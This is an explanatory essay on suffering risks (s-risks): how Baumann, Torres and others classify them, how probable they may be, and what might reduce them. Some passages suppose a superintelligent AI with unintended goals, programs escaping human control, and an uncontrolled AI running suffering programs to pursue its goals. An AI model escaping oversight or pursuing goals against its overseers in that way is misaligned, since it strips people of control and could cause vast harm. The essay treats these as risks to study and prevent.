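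80,000 Hours credits its three kinds of s-risk to the Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Baumann's typology, but it describes agential s-risks more broadly. Its description includes harm from indifference to other groups and from "negative-sum strategic interactions", in which the participants together lose more than they gain. Baumann treats indifference as typical of incidental s-risks. 80,000 Hours also classes factory farming as incidental, although indifference to animals is a large part of why it continues. Its classification makes more sense if "indifference" refers to people who deliberately harm a group because they don't care what happens to it.

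War also fits more than one category. Baumann discusses it under agential s-risks and includes the suffering of combatants. But an army that wants territory may only need to stop enemy soldiers from fighting. Their pain is then a side effect, so it is incidental by the two-question test. Torturing prisoners to force a surrender is agential by the same test.

In a review of Baumann's 2022 book, *Avoiding the Worst*, Mat Rozas (2023) describes incidental s-risks as the unwanted result of a process that is highly beneficial for some agents. Baumann's typology doesn't require this benefit. If the requirement were strict, accidental contamination of another planet would be hard to classify, because it might benefit nobody. It is better to ask only whether an agent caused the suffering without wanting it.

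### Torres's "agential risk"

The phrase "agential risk" has another meaning in the study of existential risk. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argued that researchers had paid too much attention to dangerous technologies and too little to the agents who might use them. Torres imagined one world with many technologies that could wipe out a species but peaceful, compassionate inhabitants, and another with only one such technology but inhabitants who love war. Anyone who looked only at the technology would think the peaceful world was more dangerous.

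Torres uses "agential risk" for a person, group or superintelligent AI that could cause an existential catastrophe "through error or terror". A scientist who accidentally released a deadly virus would therefore count. Baumann's use of "agential" excludes accidents and requires astronomical suffering rather than extinction. Someone who tried to kill everyone painlessly would be an agential risk by Torres's definition but would not pose an s-risk.

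*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) later used the term for agents willing to destroy the world and sorted them by their goals, which might be to kill much of the human population, destroy civilisation, start a global or apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. None of these goals requires suffering on an astronomical scale, so evidence about such people isn't necessarily evidence about agential s-risks.

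### Other ways to sort s-risks

Baumann also distinguishes known from unknown s-risks, which helps guard against availability bias, the tendency to think that whatever comes to mind easily is typical. A detailed story about suffering digital miners may make that future seem more likely than others that nobody has imagined. Nobody can give a specific example of an unknown s-risk, since describing it would make it known, but unknown s-risks could be incidental, agential or natural. For example, future agents might have new reasons to cause harm, or scientists might discover that the universe already contains vast natural suffering.

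Sorting s-risks by victim (humans, other animals or artificial minds) helps to identify victims whom people may overlook. Baumann mostly chose examples involving animals and artificial minds because he thinks people are more likely to neglect them. Sorting by victim also helps researchers decide what evidence they need, since finding out whether a fish feels pain is a different task from finding out whether a program does. Greta would be hard to place because she is a copy of a human mind running on a computer.

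Baumann's distinction between influenceable and non-influenceable s-risks helps people avoid wasted effort. He counts an s-risk as influenceable if preventing it is possible in principle, even if very difficult, so calling a risk influenceable doesn't mean that a project to prevent it is likely to succeed.

Baumann notes that, according to some decision theories, our choices might matter even in places that no signal from us could reach. Suppose a civilisation in such a place reasons almost exactly as we do. If we decide to treat digital minds well, it has probably made the same decision. Some theories count this as a reason to treat digital minds well, while others count only the effects our choice causes.

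Knutsson discusses risk factors, which make s-risks more likely or more severe. Those in the literature include large-scale space colonisation, conflict and malevolent actors. He suggests adding some philosophical ideas, such as the belief that humanity has a cosmic purpose to settle the universe, or that creating happy lives is important even if this means more extreme suffering. He stresses that a risk factor may still be beneficial overall, and that calling an idea a risk factor is no reason to silence it. Thinking in terms of risk factors is useful when one factor contributes to several kinds of s-risk. For example, space colonisation could give people room for digital mines, prisons and new ecosystems.

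### Gaps and overlaps

Baumann's three kinds cover every s-risk if "natural" includes everything not caused by an agent's actions. This is true by definition, so there may still be ways an s-risk could happen that nobody has thought of. It can also be unclear what counts as an agent. If simple programs escaped human control, copied themselves and evolved into suffering minds, they might resemble wildlife more than people. The s-risk would still be incidental, because people wrote the original programs.

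The division also works for suffering on a smaller scale. Rozas thinks Baumann's threshold is too restrictive and would apply the term "s-risk" to possible futures with "substantial amounts of suffering". Factory farming might then qualify, depending on what counts as substantial, but it would still be incidental because its cause would be the same. People can therefore test the categories on real cases without first agreeing on how much suffering makes an s-risk.

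One future can contain all three kinds of s-risk. Two powers might fight over a star system, torture each other's prisoners and ignore a nearby planet full of starving animals. The categories are therefore better for sorting causes of suffering than whole futures, though some causes, such as painful training and the mistaken AI, can also be hard to classify.

These borderline cases are a minor problem for someone deciding how to respond. People who disagree about the category can still agree on what is more useful to know: whether an agent would accept a painless alternative, whether it gains by making the suffering worse, and whether anyone can help.

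Overlaps matter more when people add up probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 3 per cent chance of a future with an incidental s-risk and a 2 per cent chance of one with an agential s-risk. If those figures include a 1 per cent chance of a future with both, the chance of at least one is 4 per cent rather than 5.

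## How likely each kind is, and what would prevent it

Nobody has measured the probability of any kind of s-risk. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past s-risks to count. Baumann points out that people who study s-risks also get no clear feedback that would help them improve their predictions.

The likelihood of an s-risk also depends on how the term is defined. The claim that the future will be worse than extinction is much stronger than the claim that it will contain more suffering than Earth has seen so far.

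### Compared with extinction

In his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. People who worry about extinction already think someone might build a superintelligent AI with goals that nobody wanted, and many of them also discuss artificial minds. Daniel said s-risks require no technology beyond these. He concluded that anyone who worries about AI-related extinction but not s-risks has to explain the difference.

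One possible explanation is that an s-risk requires more things to go wrong. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI kills everyone. For it to cause vast suffering afterwards, programs must be able to suffer (say a 70 per cent chance), the AI must have a use for such programs (30 per cent), and programs that can't suffer must be less convenient (50 per cent). The chance of extinction followed by an s-risk is then about 0.5 per cent. If 1 per cent of the futures in which humanity survives also contain an s-risk, the total is about 1.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how s-risks could be several times less likely than extinction without being negligible.

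80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks are much less likely than extinction, but it uses the term for outcomes worse than extinction, whereas Daniel uses it for severe suffering that far exceeds Earth's past total, so both could be right. DiGiovanni also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, but none of the three gives a numerical estimate.

Daniel warns against trusting the feeling that s-risks are absurd. Availability bias can make a much-discussed scenario seem too likely, but it also makes people underestimate the likelihood of events that have never happened, because they have no example to remember.

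### What a 2026 survey measured

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including harm to the welfare of AI systems, over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could change their ratings after seeing other people's reasons.

However, these ratings don't measure s-risks. The scale covered harm to humans and their institutions, and its highest level, "catastrophic", meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers asked participants to adapt the column on human and civil rights for AI systems, which they found difficult. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgement of how much the risk mattered. The study reports that all 24 risks had more than a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, but this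 doesn't mean experts saw a 5 per cent chance of astronomical suffering.

Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey is somewhat more relevant, because a fifth of its participants expected digital minds to have negative total welfare in their first decade. But total welfare could be negative without astronomical suffering, and an s-risk could begin much later.

Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. Combined with Daniel's comparison, this would suggest a somewhat lower chance for s-risks, though that estimate would be a guess based on another guess.

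### The case for a low probability

The main reason to expect s-risks to be unlikely is that most agents seek happiness and very few want suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz used this in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) to argue that a future with humanity would probably be better than one without it. They expect our descendants to have roughly the values that people today would hold after careful thought, and the technology to act on them. Our descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists in space, or settle space before a crueller civilisation does.

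In a 2021 reply, DiGiovanni agrees that factory farming will probably end or become more humane, but doubts that it will turn out to be a unique mistake. Someone in 1921 might have predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause. Moral attitudes did improve in many ways over the next century, but factory farming grew enormously. DiGiovanni thinks people could make a similar mistake with artificial minds, which may be even harder to sympathise with than chickens.

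He also argues that a very good future may require many things to go right together. If it requires ten independent things, each with a 90 per cent chance, the chance of getting all ten is about 35 per cent. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of utopia, but less reason to expect s-risks, because most of the remaining futures could be mediocre or empty. An s-risk also has requirements, such as a huge population that nobody is able or willing to help.

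Although DiGiovanni doubts that preventing extinction is clearly good, he firmly opposes trying to cause extinction. Any such attempt would discredit efforts to reduce suffering and could bring about other catastrophes.

Cruel motives are rare, which makes s-risks from sadism less likely. Their rarity is less reassuring about suffering that results from threats or as a by-product.

### Adding up many routes

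People who take s-risks seriously often reply that a future with vast suffering could come about in many ways. Each may be unlikely, but only one has to happen. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

Psychologists have found that people often underestimate totals of this kind. Some even judge one event to be more likely than a group of events that includes it, although the group must be at least as likely.

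The calculation is correct, but its result depends heavily on assuming the scenarios are independent. Many s-risks share requirements, such as space settlement or programs that can suffer. Suppose all ten scenarios require a condition with a 5 per cent chance of being met, and each has a 20 per cent chance if it is. Each scenario still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is less than half what it would be if they were independent.

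| Ten scenarios | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 9.6% |
| 1% each, all requiring a condition with a 5% chance | 4.5% |
| 1% each, either all happening or none | 1% |
| 0.1% each, independent | 1% |
| 0.01% each, independent | 0.1% |

Splitting one scenario into several can also inflate the total probability. "Digital miners suffer" could become one scenario about miners on asteroids and another about miners on moons. If someone gives each the 1 per cent that the original had, the total rises even though they have learnt nothing about the future.

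The argument is therefore a good reply to someone who dismisses s-risks because each story about them sounds far-fetched. But it can't show whether the total probability is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, because that depends on the probabilities people start with.

### Is this Pascal's wager?

The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that living as a believer is wise even if God's existence is uncertain, because the stakes are infinite. In the version Daniel discusses, hell is so bad that people should try to avoid it however unlikely it is. Critics of work on s-risks might say it relies on the same trick, with astronomical suffering in place of hell.

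Daniel replies that the wager relies on one arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, with no reason to think that the hell they describe is more likely than one that punishes the opposite behaviour. Worries about s-risks are based on scientific theories and on what people know about wars, farms and technology, which give reasons to consider some scenarios more likely than others.

This answers the charge that s-risks are arbitrary, but very small probabilities raise a separate problem. Suppose one project would remove a 10 per cent chance of a million units of suffering, and another would remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁰ units. The first prevents 100,000 units in expectation and the second 100 million, so a simple expected-value calculation favours the second by a factor of a thousand. Many people would still choose the first, and DiGiovanni notes that under some decision theories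 it is irrational to let arbitrarily small probabilities outweigh much more likely harms.

He thinks s-risks may be likely enough to matter under these theories, though he acknowledges that nobody has made a case that they are highly probable. A 1 per cent risk would clearly be worth attention, since people wear seat belts on journeys far safer than that.

But an individual's chance of making a difference is much smaller than the risk itself. If a thousand people together could reduce a 1 per cent risk to 0.9 per cent, each would on average reduce it by one in a million. That is closer to the chance of dying on a long drive than to one in a trillion. The comparison with Pascal would be much fairer if the risk itself were one in a billion.

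### Which kind might cause the most suffering

Daniel considers accidents and conflict much more likely causes of s-risks than evil intent. DiGiovanni agrees that any given agent is unlikely to want suffering, but notes that most of the ways agential s-risks could happen have some precedent. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying, but leaves open how much expected suffering comes from each kind.

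Probability is only one part of that question. The expected suffering from a scenario is

probability × number of victims × duration × intensity

The three kinds plausibly differ in how many beings would suffer, how intensely and for how long. Incidental suffering could affect as many beings as an economy employs, but their owner has no reason to make them suffer more than the work requires, and the suffering may end when a cheaper method appears. In the agential case, a sadist or someone making a threat has reason to make the suffering as intense as possible, and a sadist also has reason to prolong it. Natural suffering could continue for hundreds of millions of years, but each planet can support only a limited number of animals.

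In the example below, the number of victims, duration and intensity are all relative to the incidental case.

| Kind | Probability | Victims | Duration | Intensity | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Agential | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Natural | 10% | 0.001 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

Here the natural s-risk is the most likely and the agential one the least likely, but the agential one accounts for most of the expected suffering. If torture were only 10 times as intense as the suffering of a digital worker, rather than 100 times, the incidental s-risk would account for most of it. Nobody knows how to measure such ratios, even in humans, which is a good reason not to put all the effort into preventing one kind.

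DiGiovanni makes two assumptions when he recommends focusing on the worst outcomes. The first is that a few factors account for much of the suffering, and that people alive now can influence them. He compares this to looking for a single remedy for mental illness, which would be disappointing if every illness had a different cause. The second is that preventing the worst futures would achieve more than removing the suffering in a typical one. He finds this plausible partly because people may cure familiar causes of suffering anyway as they become richer and more capable. Anyone who doubts either assumption has more reason to work on suffering that exists today, for which the evidence is much better.

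### Can anyone tell what would help?

Even someone convinced that s-risks matter might have no idea how to reduce them, because the effects of an action over millions of years are hard to foresee. Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness".

One difficulty is that a reform's influence fades. If its effects have a 10 per cent chance of being wiped out in any given century, the chance that it still matters after 10,000 years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. But if the world enters a lasting state (lock-in) within 50 years, the reform only has to survive until then, and it has about a 95 per cent chance of doing so. Lock-in therefore makes planning for the far future more realistic.

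It doesn't show which state is better. Suppose a reform will change the chance of entering the worse state by one percentage point, but its supporters are only 60 per cent sure that it will lower the chance rather than raise it. The expected reduction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 percentage points. If they are 50 per cent sure, the expected reduction is zero.

How soon lock-in might happen depends largely on AI. DiGiovanni cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median date of 2059 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Some newer forecasts are much earlier. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of its expert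 panel will agree such AI exists. The experts' median date for its arrival, assuming it arrives by then, was 2050.

These forecasts use different definitions, so the 27-year gap between 2032 and 2059 doesn't measure how much opinion has changed. They also concern what AI will be able to do, not whether anyone's values will become permanent. But if the earlier dates are right, people have less time to influence the first systems that could cause lock-in.

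DiGiovanni's other answer to cluelessness is to help future people act, since they will know more about the dangers they face. We could study what makes s-risks more likely, or strengthen the norm against taking risks with other beings' suffering. We would still have to judge which knowledge and norms will help, and future people may have less time to prepare than we do.

### Baumann's risk factors

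In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), Baumann takes another approach to uncertainty. He looks for risk factors instead of trying to predict a particular scenario, just as a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without knowing which disease it would cause. He borrows the idea from disaster planning, where bad government is a risk factor because it can weaken the response to an earthquake and increase the damage, even though it doesn't cause the earthquake.

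Advanced technology is a risk factor for s-risks because it gives agents more power to cause suffering on a vast scale. DiGiovanni's guide suggests other risk factors, such as political polarisation and races between AI developers.

Risk factors can matter most in combination. Suppose an s-risk requires an agent with enough power to cause it, a motive for doing so, and nobody able to stop it. If these have independent chances of 50, 10 and 20 per cent, the chance of all three is 1 per cent. Halving all three chances would cut the risk to an eighth. Getting the same result by working only on motives would require reducing the chance of a motive from 10 to 1.25 per cent, which might be much harder than halving all three.

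### Cheaper alternatives and wider concern

People can make incidental suffering less likely by reducing what an agent saves with the harmful method, or by increasing the agent's concern.

Reducing what an agent saves by allowing suffering is often easier, because it doesn't require anyone to change their values. Animal-free meat may do this on farms, and research into painless ways for programs to learn might do it for digital workers. But nobody can confidently design such a learning method without knowing what makes a program suffer. Such a method also wouldn't help when an agent's purpose requires the suffering, such as when it wants a perfectly accurate simulation of a person in pain.

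Wider moral concern would help in more situations, including many that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni expects that even a minority who cared about powerless beings could prevent much incidental and natural suffering if the political system encouraged compromise. For example, if most voters cared little either way about digital workers, the minority could support the majority on taxes in return for a law protecting those workers.

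But concern can backfire, because people who come to see digital lives as valuable may want to create more of them. Suppose a civilisation would have created 100 billion digital minds, 10 per cent of them miserable. If greater concern reduces that share to 2 per cent but leads the civilisation to create a trillion minds, the number of miserable ones rises from 10 billion to 20 billion. Greater concern could also make a near miss worse, so DiGiovanni doesn't assume that it always reduces s-risks. A campaign against creating miserable lives would be less likely to cause the first problem than one that praised digital life in general.

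Keeping AI under human control would also help, since an uncontrolled AI might run vast numbers of suffering programs to pursue its goals. But people with ordinary values might still neglect digital minds, which adds to DiGiovanni's doubts about relying on AI alignment to reduce s-risks.

### Checks on power and fewer conflicts

The main protection against sadists is to keep them from gaining unchecked power, since cheaper painless methods would not stop them. DiGiovanni recommends that AI laboratories protect their systems from hackers and strengthen the checks on their own leaders. He also thinks more stable democracies would help.

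Many people who have never heard of s-risks also want to prevent extreme concentrations of power. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that concentrated power had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. They were rating harm to humans on a far smaller scale than an s-risk, but some of the same checks would help prevent both.

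The desire for revenge is harder to control from outside because so many people share it. DiGiovanni suggests publicising the philosophical arguments against making wrongdoers suffer for its own sake. Like other efforts to change values, this would matter most if it happened before anyone's values became permanent.

Conflicts need different remedies, since the agents involved may want to avoid suffering but be unable to trust each other. Researchers in the field of cooperative AI look for ways to solve this problem. One idea is to let AIs read each other's programs before they act. Suppose two AIs can each cooperate or attack, with these results:

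| | The other cooperates | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Each AI does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose one AI runs a program that cooperates if the other's program is an exact copy and attacks otherwise. The other AI gets 3 if it runs the same program and at most 1 if it runs anything else, so it has a reason to copy the program. Once both run it, neither can gain by switching.

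Requiring an exact copy is too strict in practice, because two well-meaning AIs from different laboratories would almost certainly have different programs. Each would also need proof that the program it had read was the one actually running. Researchers are working on more flexible versions, and on surrogate goals and ways to reveal private information.

An AI company racing its competitors has little reason to spend time on precautions against rare disasters, because those precautions don't make its product better at ordinary tasks. DiGiovanni hopes that coordination between laboratories would reduce competitive pressure and make their AIs less likely to end up with incompatible ideas of a fair bargain. 80,000 Hours suggests that international cooperation would weaken the incentives for war, hostage-taking and torture.

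### Willingness to help wild animals

Settling space to help wild animals could cause more incidental and agential suffering than the natural suffering it relieves. Suppose settlers of a region of space have a 50 per cent chance of relieving one unit of natural suffering there and a 5 per cent chance of creating 100 new units. In expectation, settlement then relieves 0.5 units and causes 5. It would reduce expected suffering only if the chance of creating the 100 new units were below 0.5 per cent.

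If people are going to settle the region anyway, making them more willing to relieve the natural suffering there is useful, as DiGiovanni recommends. Raising the chance that they do so from 50 to 60 per cent prevents another 0.1 units of suffering in expectation, without creating any new danger.

The calculation could also change if another civilisation would otherwise take the region. If it cared less about suffering than humans do, human settlement might reduce suffering overall. But the two civilisations might fight over the region, which could be worse than leaving it to either of them. DiGiovanni thinks people would be better able to judge the risks of settlement if they researched how common and how compassionate such civilisations are likely to be.

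### Targeted and broad work

DiGiovanni distinguishes targeted measures, which are meant to block a particular path to an s-risk, from broad ones, which could help with many paths. Stronger security at an AI laboratory is fairly targeted, while reducing political polarisation is broad. A targeted measure changes fewer things, so it has fewer ways to backfire, but it may be wasted if the danger comes from somewhere else. A broad measure depends less on one prediction, but its effects are harder to trace.

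He thinks the more robust targeted options include research on avoiding conflict between AIs, research on preventing near misses, and coordination and security at AI laboratories. His broad options include moral norms against risking large-scale suffering and more stable political institutions. He warns that promoting suffering-focused ethics could inspire reckless attempts to reduce suffering by people who overestimate how well they can predict the results. It could also provoke others to promote the opposite values, so that both sides waste their efforts.

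80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people in the world do any of this work specifically to prevent s-risks. In a field this small, someone new may find important work that nobody has started, though much of the most useful work may already be under way for other reasons. For instance, many people try to reduce polarisation because they want better government. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to reduce s-risks to learn the subject well before they try anything ambitious.
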